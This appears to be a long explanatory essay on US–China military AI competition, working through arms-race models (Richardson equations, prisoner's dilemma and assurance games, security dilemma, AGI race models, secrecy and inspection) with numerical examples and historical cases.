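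Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports that when Hegseth announced the command, he also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich will lead it. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Musk's companies sell launches and AI to the government. Both men therefore stand to profit from the study's conclusions, though they also know the technology better than most generals do. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

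### Telling a reason from a pretext

Outsiders who can't see the secret evidence can still check whether a claim fits the programme it is meant to justify, most simply by comparing dates. If an official someday argues that a Chinese breach of the Shenzhen understanding made the Autonomous Warfare Command necessary, the argument will fail, because Hegseth announced the command seven weeks before Shenzhen and had promised Congress a smaller version in April. A breach might justify enlarging the command, but not creating it.

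Plans that predate their current justification are harder to interpret. The Biden administration launched the drone programme in 2023 as Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap drones to counter China. According to a commentary in Defense One (2026), it had stalled by 2025 amid criticism in Congress and without steady funding, and the Pentagon folded it into the new group. Since then the product has stayed much the same, but the reasons given for it have expanded from China to include Ukraine, Iran and the falling price of computing. New wars supplied new evidence for the original idea, and an agency that had dropped its plans after Ukraine would look foolish. The added reasons therefore don't show that the Pentagon was looking for a use for drones it already wanted. An old plan becomes suspicious when its supporters keep it after the evidence for it has gone, which happened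 with the missile gap but hasn't happened with drones.

Vague claims deserve less trust than specific ones because nobody can disprove them. Marks gave two prices and a kind of attack, which a naval analyst can dispute. The June memorandum's line about competitors and human oversight does not specify a country, weapon or incident. An official with a sensitive source might have to be that vague, but could usually name the country and the kind of weapon without exposing anyone.

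A justification also needs to show that the proposed response would help if the claim behind it were true. If cheap drones threaten expensive ships, it makes sense to buy cheap drones and defences against them. Classifying every system is harder to justify. Marks told the same conference that soldiers at an Alabama camp were handling six to eight kinds of drone and needed one or two standard ones, and equipment meant for use "across the entire formation" will be hard to keep secret for long. The complaint about human oversight is a weaker justification, because faster American adoption does nothing to stop rivals from letting machines decide too much. Publishing an example or proposing a common rule might.

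The *PLA Daily* commentary also gets a mixed result. It appeared during the American campaign it cites, and it specifies what the Chinese army should buy. But Chinese strategists were writing about "intelligentised" warfare years before the war in Iran, and the list also includes warehouses, driverless supply trucks and the screening of hostile public opinion. An American air campaign is a plausible reason for better early warning, but it has little to do with controlling what people read.

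## When does suspicion lead both sides to arm?

An accusation against a rival may only help someone win a budget argument at home, or it may start a build-up that neither government wanted. Scholars have mostly used two kinds of model to study which happens. One is a pair of equations in which each country reacts to the other's arms. The other is a game in which each country chooses whether to arm, and its best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Both came from the study of armies, navies and nuclear weapons, and researchers have since adapted the games to AI.

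### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and tried to describe the causes of war mathematically. Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020) sets out his equations for two rival countries, A and B:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the arms of A and B, and t is time, so dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms grow.
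- k is how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and l is how strongly B reacts to A's.
- a and b measure fatigue, the drag that a country's existing arms put on further growth.
- g and h measure grievance, a steady push to arm that doesn't depend on anyone's arms. A negative value means goodwill.

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. The second condition gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting this into the first and multiplying by b gives abx = klx + kh + bg, so the two equilibrium levels are:

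x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

An equilibrium matters only if the countries return to it after a disturbance. Suppose a disturbance moves both away from it, and the gap then changes in proportion to e^(rt), where r is the rate of growth. Substituting this into the equations gives (r + a)(r + b) = kl. If ab > kl, the left side exceeds kl at r = 0 and increases as r rises, so r must be negative and the gap shrinks. If kl > ab, some positive r solves the equation and the gap grows. The arms race therefore settles down only if ab > kl, meaning that the two countries' fatigue outweighs their reactions to each other.

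In this example, a = b = 1, g = h = 10, and the two sides are equally suspicious, so k = l. The equilibrium is then 10/(1 − k) for each side. In the table, both sides start at 20 and one unit of time is a year.

| k and l | Level after 1 year | Level after 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 71 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 226 | No limit |

If suspicion raises k and l from 0.5 to 0.9, the final level is five times as high. With slightly more suspicion, there is no limit. After a year the two suspicious cases are still close, at 28 and 33, so an official watching the first new weapons arrive could hardly tell whether the race would level off.

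Suspicion on one side is enough to raise arms on both. If only A becomes more suspicious, with k at 0.9 and l still at 0.5, A's arms level ends up at about 35 and B's at about 27. B trusts A as much as before, but it arms further in response to A's larger arsenal.

An accusation could also increase grievance. If g and h rise from 10 to 15 while k and l stay at 0.5, each side's level rises from 20 to 30 and stops there. Grievance can make a stable race more expensive, but not unstable. An accusation is more dangerous when it changes how a government interprets everything the rival builds afterwards, as an accusation of cheating on an agreement is likely to do.

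Smith notes that adding a third country can also cause a runaway race, even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them would stop at 25, but with all three, each country's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds the fatigue of 1. This matters for the United States, China and Russia, since a programme that Washington justifies by pointing to one rival also alarms the other.

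Richardson's equations leave out choice. He described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and nobody in the model can propose a limit or wait for better evidence. Each country in the model reacts to the other's true level of arms, whereas American officials in the 1950s reacted to Soviet missiles that did not exist. The basic model also assumes that countries react immediately. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay in decision-making to a modified version and finds that the equilibrium loses stability once the delay passes a critical length. For AI, the most important omission is technology. The model measures the quantity of arms, so it does not capture a software update that doubles a swarm's effectiveness without adding drones.

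Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances before the First World War. If both sides have the same k and a, adding the equations predicts a straight line when yearly growth in total spending is plotted against the total. His four data points fell very close to a line, and Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes him as "incredulous about the marvelously good fit". The line implied that goodwill between the alliances could have offset £194 million of spending. The four countries spent £199 million in 1909, the year the race began by his account.

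Four points are very few, and later tests have given the model less support. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. Data from India and Pakistan for 1962 to 1997 gave better support than most, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. A more fundamental problem is that spending on both sides can grow exponentially without either reacting to the other. Each may be responding to its own arms industry, or both to a third country. Rising American and Chinese spending on military AI therefore does not by itself show that either country is reacting to the other. The model is more useful as a warning about strong reactions than as a forecast.

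### Two games with opposite lessons

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. In the assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will also restrain itself. The games differ only in whether arming alone is better for a side than mutual restraint. The payoffs below are for one side, and higher numbers are better.

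| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 3 |
| It arms alone | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival arms. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 2(1 − p) on average and arming is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. Arming is better by 1 whatever p is. An accusation that raises p from 10 to 90 per cent does not change the decision, because the government would have armed anyway. It might still repeat the accusation to persuade its own legislature.

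In the assurance game, if p is the chance that the other side arms, restraint is worth 3(1 − p), or 3 − 3p, and arming is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p. Restraint is better if 3 − 3p > 2 − p, that is, if p is below one half. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent gets 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from arming, so it restrains. If an accusation, true or false, raises its estimate to 60 per cent, restraint is worth 1.2 and arming 1.4, so it arms.

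The conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma holds only if the sides play it once. Suppose they play every year, and each shows restraint until the other arms, then arms forever. If next year's payoff counts d times as much as this year's, restraint is worth 2/(1 − d) in total, while cheating is worth 3 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if d is at least one half. Under this strategy, a government that believes a false accusation will arm, which ends the cooperation just as real cheating would.

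### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to explain why states that want only to be safe can still end up in arms races. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts with a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but each can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag. If one hunter says he doubts the others, he gives them a reason to doubt him. They become more likely to leave, so he has more reason to leave first. A public accusation can likewise make two states more likely to arm, even if both wanted restraint.

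A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis reprints, concerns a railway race with Russia near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he recommended building. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build, the only one that might have made the expense unnecessary.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. British ministers saw the German fleet as a threat and their own as a precaution. Jervis thinks they were half right, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain.

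He thinks the dilemma depends most on how badly a state would suffer if it restrained itself and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could ignore small disturbances in Europe, while Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, felt it had to act early. With military AI, a country that discovered a rival had secretly broken a limit could probably recover if the violation was a few hundred drones, but might not if it was a cyber weapon able to disable its command network on the first day of a war.

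The dilemma also depends on military technology. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) restates Jervis's two conditions: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. These conditions combine to give four cases.

| | Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Offensive and defensive arms look different |
|---|---|---|
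| Attack has the advantage | Most dangerous; precautions look like preparations for attack | Attack is tempting, but peaceful states can set themselves apart and there is likely to be warning |
| Defence has the advantage | Arms still cause alarm, but states can more easily be safe together | Safest; states can protect themselves without threatening others |

Much of military AI can be used for either attack or defence. A program that finds flaws in computer networks can help its owner repair them at home or exploit them abroad. A drone swarm can sink an invasion fleet or clear the way for one. A short-range air-defence battery looks more defensive, though it could also protect an advancing army. It is harder to say whether AI favours attack, because cheap drones threaten the attacker's ships as well as the defender's. If it does, suspicion is most dangerous when it concerns the systems governments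 are now buying.

### Does firmness deter or provoke?

Governments can disagree about how to respond to a rival they suspect of cheating. In the deterrence view, the rival cheats because it expects to get away with it, so a government should expose the cheating, arm in response and wait for the rival to back down. In the spiral view, the rival is arming because it is afraid, so exposure and new weapons would confirm its fears and make it arm faster.

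Supporters of each view cite a famous disaster. British leaders in the 1930s thought that mutual fear had helped cause the First World War, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. This policy would have been sensible towards a Germany satisfied with its position, but Jervis says it "helped destroy Europe". Supporters of the other view usually cite the years before 1914, although the German fleet shows that fear was not always mistaken then.

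Supporters of deterrence find it especially hard to recognize an innocent rival. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming to be a target of the NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis treats this as a failure of empathy. If a government assumes that everyone knows its arms are defensive, it will take any objection as proof of bad intentions. If the United States assumed this about its drones, it would see bad intentions both in a Chinese complaint about them and in a Chinese decision to build drones in response.

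The dispute is partly about which game the rival is playing. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma will take advantage of trust, so firmness does little harm and may help. A rival in an assurance game may have been ready to restrain itself until it was accused. Jervis also describes Chicken, a game in which mutual arming is the worst outcome for both sides. A state that expects its rival to arm should then back down, so each tries to convince the other that it won't back down. A threat to answer every Chinese AI programme with a larger American one makes sense in Chicken, but could destroy an agreement in the assurance game.

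A government that doesn't know whether its rival is cheating or frightened can choose responses that would be acceptable in either case. Stronger air defences or better protected networks would limit what a cheating rival could gain, and a frightened rival would find them less threatening than a secret swarm. This works only if the rival can recognise these measures as defensive.

### How costly signals can rebuild trust

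A promise of restraint proves little, because a hostile government can make it too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studies signals that are too risky for such a government to send. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a numerical version. A peaceful state gets 2 if both sides restrain, 1 if it arms alone, 0 if both arm and −1 if it restrains alone. A hostile state gets 2 from arming alone and 1 from mutual restraint, and its other payoffs match the peaceful state's. The two sides play twice, first over a smaller issue and then over the main one, with the smaller issue's payoffs a fraction s of the main issue's. Each side believes the other is peaceful with probability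 t.

Restraint over the smaller issue is evidence that a state is peaceful only if peaceful states choose it and hostile ones don't. A hostile state that arms at once gains 2s if the other side is peaceful, which has probability t, so its expected gain is 2st. But arming reveals that it is hostile, so it gains nothing on the main issue. If it poses as peaceful instead, its expected gain is t(s + 2) − (1 − t)s, because it can exploit a trusting partner when the main issue arrives. Arming at once is better for the hostile state if s is greater than 2t.

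A peaceful state expects a payoff of t(2s + 2) − (1 − t)s if it shows restraint and ts if it arms. When t is below one half, it therefore accepts the risk of restraint if s is below 2t/(1 − 2t). When t is above one half, peaceful states trust each other enough to cooperate without a signal.

If each side sees a 20 per cent chance that the other is peaceful, the first issue should be worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the main one. If they see only a 10 per cent chance, the range is 20 to 25 per cent. In theory, a suitable first issue always exists, however low trust falls. But the range narrows quickly, and governments can't measure the stakes of a drone agreement to the nearest few per cent.

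Yoder and Haynes had volunteers play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd's theory predicts, cooperative signals worked best at intermediate stakes, but they worked less well than expected. Pairs of peaceful players often still competed, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. Volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like heads of government, though a defence ministry seems unlikely to be more trusting.

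*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that when defence has the advantage, hostile states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. A state then has to make large concessions to prove it is peaceful. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only if offensive and defensive arms look different and neither has the advantage. His cases include the naval race between Britain and Germany, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies.

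By this standard, Xi Jinping's remark that AI must remain under human control and Scott Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding are not costly signals. A government planning to ignore the rule could have said the same. Giving up a long-range strike drone while keeping air defences would be a stronger signal, if the rival could confirm it.

### Recent models of AI races

Most recent models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Superintelligence here means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, a much narrower meaning than in the Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" for AI. How much shared danger the model builders assume largely determines whether their models produce a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

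In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two identical countries. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has only a chance x. If either accelerates, both lose c from accidents, misuse or conflict.

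A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. With c = 1, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. With c = 4, a country holds back if it thinks its rival is less than 50 per cent likely to accelerate, just as in the simple game. With c = 20, it holds back if it thinks that chance is below 90 per cent. In a version with repeated decisions, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits until then.

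Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that supporters of a race have already assumed a large c. A system that could defeat any army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and rivals might go to war to stop its completion. On the reading of their payoffs that fits this argument, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. A state with those preferences would race only if it thought there was more than an eight in nine chance that its rival was racing. They conclude that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. But they chose the numbers to illustrate a type of game, and no government has endorsed them.

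*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite result. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. Safety work slows a country down, so each does as little of it as possible. The formula leaves out the risk of a shared disaster because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a distant one. That omission makes racing the best choice in the model. Some officials may think this way, but the model doesn't show that they are right.

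*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reduces the dispute to a single threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which building alone stops being attractive. If winning has a value of W, catastrophe −D and mutual restraint zero, the threshold is W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any probability above 10 per cent turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. One reader objected that a leader might value victory far more than this, for example as a route to a much longer life.

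The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but fear of losing reduces how much suspicion a state can tolerate. For example, when W is 1, D is 9, the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the harm from losing is 1, a state restrains itself as long as it puts the chance that its rival is building below 56 per cent. If the harm from losing is 5, the limit falls to 29 per cent. Officials who describe defeat as worse and worse therefore make an agreement more fragile, even when restraint would be best for both sides. Jervis made the same point, in a different setting, about the harm of being exploited.

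Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the countries differ in capability. Each either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. Suppose the two are level, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). Their formulas then give three ranges for the cost of catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win:

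- below about 1.6, both countries race;
- between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game;
- above about 8.9, both pause even without trust.

When one country is far ahead, the leader can pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races to catch up. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a related problem, which is that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A symmetrical model leaves out this difficulty, since the leader can find mutual restraint attractive when its rival finds it intolerable.

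In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies adjust their speed at every moment instead of choosing once. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading system moves further beyond what that research can handle. At low risk, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is a race. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) are possible, and at high risk the companies no longer race without limit. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. The companies in the model maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Another RAND author, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared risks that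 build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Which game are the United States and China in?

Rival states probably face more than one kind of situation. The models that favour restraint assume a possible catastrophe that would harm both sides, and ordinary military AI poses a weaker version of that risk. A faulty targeting program mostly harms the people it wrongly selects. A drone swarm could start a war by accident, which would hurt both countries, but its owner may well decide that the advantage of having the swarm outweighs that risk. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Their optimism is about superintelligence, so their figure of eight in nine does not apply to drones.

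The record of agreements fits this division. Biden and Xi accepted a specific limit on the use of nuclear weapons, where a mistake could destroy both countries, but neither government has accepted a numerical limit on drones. This is weak evidence, though, because the nuclear limit required neither government to give up anything it was known to want.

Officials' documents can show how they rank the outcomes. Pete Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" resembles the condition for a prisoner's dilemma in the RAND model, if by alignment he meant control over AI systems. But he compared only American speed with American delay and, like the British officer in 1903, did not consider what would happen if both sides held back. His memo therefore doesn't show whether he would prefer mutual restraint to an American lead. An internal Chinese or American paper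 that ranked all four outcomes would be much better evidence.

A country's behaviour would help show whether it is in an assurance game or a single prisoner's dilemma. If it receives convincing evidence that its rival has slowed down, it would be expected to do the same in an assurance game but to keep arming in a single prisoner's dilemma. The Minuteman build-up, which went ahead after the missile gap proved false, looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, though Kennedy had other motives.

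Governments could also reveal their preferences by what they will give up for reassurance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and that China would have every reason to abandon a pause if it believed American laboratories were secretly advancing. A government that thinks this way should accept some inspection of its own work in return for inspecting its rival's. One that wants to arm regardless might welcome inspections abroad but resist any at home that could catch it. Jervis suggests splitting a large bargain into small exchanges, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. For military AI, one government could suspend a single visible programme for six months and invite the other to match it. The published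 accounts of the Lima, Washington and Shenzhen meetings contain no such offer.

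## Does secrecy speed up an arms race?

Even if a government suspended one visible programme as a test of good faith, its rival would still wonder about the programmes it could not see. Such doubt can speed up an arms race, as it did during the missile gap. Some formal models predict this effect, but in others a rival that learns the truth becomes more dangerous than one that remains uncertain.

The models disagree mainly because they deal with different secrets. A government may hide how advanced its technology is, whether it has a certain weapon, where its forces are weak, or what it knows about a rival's cheating. The rival would face a different decision depending on which of these it learned.

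### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. The model has three main quantities:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from the range 0 to µ.
- Safety effort, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
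- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Capability ranges from 0 to µ and safety effort from 0 to 1, so a larger µ makes capability matter more compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, the best team can be ten points ahead of the worst, while dropping every precaution gains a team at most one point.

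Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and µ is 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount z raises a team's chance of winning by z/2, and winning is worth s more to it than losing, so the cut adds sz/2 to its expected utility. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by z in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts z/2. Because s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the reduction, so both teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster.

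If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety effort is half that capability. A team at the top of the range takes every precaution because it expects to win, while a weak team accepts more risk to improve its chances. The more capable team still wins, so the risk is high only when both teams are weak. The average risk is 33 per cent.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and sets its safety effort at 0.5, the other team can win by setting its own just under 0.2. It would do so, because it prefers a one in five chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety effort to 0.3. The other team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, and would gain nothing by it. When both capabilities are public, the average risk is 42 per cent.

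The results depend on enmity and the range of capabilities. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity and range | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in the first two. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so publishing the gap does more harm. When enmity is lower and the range is narrow, weak teams are common, and it helps if they learn that they are too far behind for racing to be worthwhile. A third team increases the danger. In the top row, it would raise the three risks to 33,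 50 and 53 per cent.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, so even the smallest lead is decisive, and only the winner's precautions matter. The teams also can't use what they learn to agree on a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and between governments that effect may matter more. An army that has tested its drones also knows something about its own capability, so the safest column doesn't really apply to it.

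### How much does a small lead matter?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of this model but let luck affect who wins. They use m, which they call "decisiveness", for how much a lead matters. A state whose score is higher by L wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)). If L is 0.1, that state has a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 62 per cent when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 20.

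As m rises without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the two models give the same results. In both models, states that know nothing are at least as safe as states that know only their own capability, and enmity makes a race more dangerous. Their results differ on public knowledge in races where luck matters. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

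In the model, openness leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart in the race, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. When luck mostly decides the outcome (low decisiveness), cutting corners gains little, so the calming effect is stronger.

They cite the missile gap as a case where secrecy made things worse, and they think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Their example of a close race made public is Sputnik, which the United States followed with its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and its rivals did not race to match the hidden arsenal.

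These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Nobody measured how many precautions each government took, and a government can buy more missiles without testing them carelessly. The atomic bomb fits the theory better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American officials were spending heavily and taking more risks. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain much of the change.

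In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also matter, because the loser tests or uses the technology too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take less care. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, safety effort can fall by half. This version is probably closer to military AI, since the United States and China will both field their systems whoever is ahead.

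### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Secrecy can also protect a country that has no advanced weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power with advanced weapons that must decide whether to attack a small power that may be building some. The big power may be a dove, which would rather not attack, a hawk, which attacks whatever it learns, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces.

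Suppose a small power thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is a dove, a 50 per cent chance that it is an opportunist and a 20 per cent chance that it is a hawk. The small power would lose 20 in an attack if it were unarmed and 10 if it were armed. A weapons programme costs 3 and works half the time. If inspectors reveal everything, hawks and opportunists attack an unarmed country, so its average loss is 14. Only hawks attack an armed one, so its average loss is 2. A successful programme therefore reduces the average loss by 12. Since the programme works half the time, its expected benefit is 6, which is more than it costs, so the small power builds.

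If the small power refuses inspections, its weapons can't deter anyone by being seen. They can only reduce the damage from an attack, which they do half the time, saving the country 10. They are therefore worth acquiring only if the chance of attack is above 60 per cent, so the small power arms some of the time instead of always. If the opportunists differ enough in what they would gain, it arms just often enough to keep the chance of attack at 60 per cent. A fifth of the opportunists then stay away because the country might be armed. Baliga and Sjöström borrow the phrase "deterrence by doubt" for this effect.

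The doubt also leads other opportunists to attack a country they would have left alone had they known it was armed. In this example, the small power does slightly worse under secrecy, with an average loss of 12 compared with 11 under disclosure, while the big power's doves and hawks benefit from the reduced arming.

Doubt about whether a small power is armed discourages it from arming only when weapons are moderately expensive. If weapons are very cheap, the small power builds them with or without inspections. If they are very expensive, it would not build them even if its weakness were exposed, and the big power does better with inspections. Between those extremes, Baliga and Sjöström find that a tough demand for inspections makes arming more likely, because the small power realises that inspections would reveal its weakness to a big power prepared to exploit it. They also explain that an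 armed country might avoid displaying its weapons because the big power could take the display as a sign that the country is reckless enough to pass them to terrorists, and attack.

The big power in this model can choose whether to attack, but it can't build more weapons. This makes the model less applicable to the United States and China, which are more likely to respond to doubts about each other's weapons by starting another weapons programme than by attacking. In the assurance game, a government arms once it thinks its rival probably will. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missiles may have made an attack on the Soviet Union look riskier, but they also helped American politicians argue for more missiles.

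### Inspection has a floor and a ceiling

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain why states so seldom use mutual inspection to get out of an arms race, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting the other side in. With enough access, neither side would need to trust the other. But an inspector looking for banned missiles may also learn where the radar is, which entrance the president uses and how many tanks are working.

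A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. In a simplified example based on the model, a state gains 6 from cheating if nobody notices and loses 4 if it is caught. If q is the chance of being caught, the state should expect to lose by cheating when 4q is greater than 6(1 − q), so q must be above 60 per cent to deter it.

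Suppose also that satellites and spies would catch 30 per cent of cheating without inspections. Each further 10 points of detection requires inspections that give the inspecting side information worth 2 in a war or a build-up. That side would lose 8 by abandoning the deal, so it keeps to the deal until inspections have added 40 points. Detection above 70 per cent is therefore unsafe for the inspected state. A deal can work between 60 and 70 per cent, but small changes in these figures can eliminate that range.

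| Situation | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection the inspected side can risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60% | 70% | A deal is possible |
| Inspections reveal twice as much | 60% | 50% | No deal |
| Undetected cheating gains 12 instead of 6 | 75% | 70% | No deal |
| Satellites and spies alone detect 65% | 60% | No inspectors needed | A deal is possible |

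If inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. On this account, a government with nothing forbidden to hide may still refuse inspectors because they could expose other secrets. Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s as an attempt to keep American intelligence away from the offices that protected Saddam Hussein. Baliga and Sjöström had used Saddam as an example of a ruler bluffing to deter his enemies. Coe and Vaynman, relying on a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz, say there is no evidence for that bluff and ample evidence against it.

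Their other cases fit the table well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies and newspapers could count them during the years they took to build. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. British ministers resisted inspection partly because it would show France how little Britain had to keep its promise of help against Germany. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept the same for American factories. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections and signed a treaty in 1987.

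Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much an agreement would have saved, since these rivals also had other reasons to arm. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest at home can make an agreement possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while states that had expected to be deceived take a chance on intensive verification. The United States and China are closer to the first group, since they have a spoken understanding and no monitoring.

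### Where military AI falls

The width of the workable range depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 weapon technologies on two scales. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

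| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970; the fewest obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft; deals rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart | Nuclear material; deals need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites; deals mostly fail |

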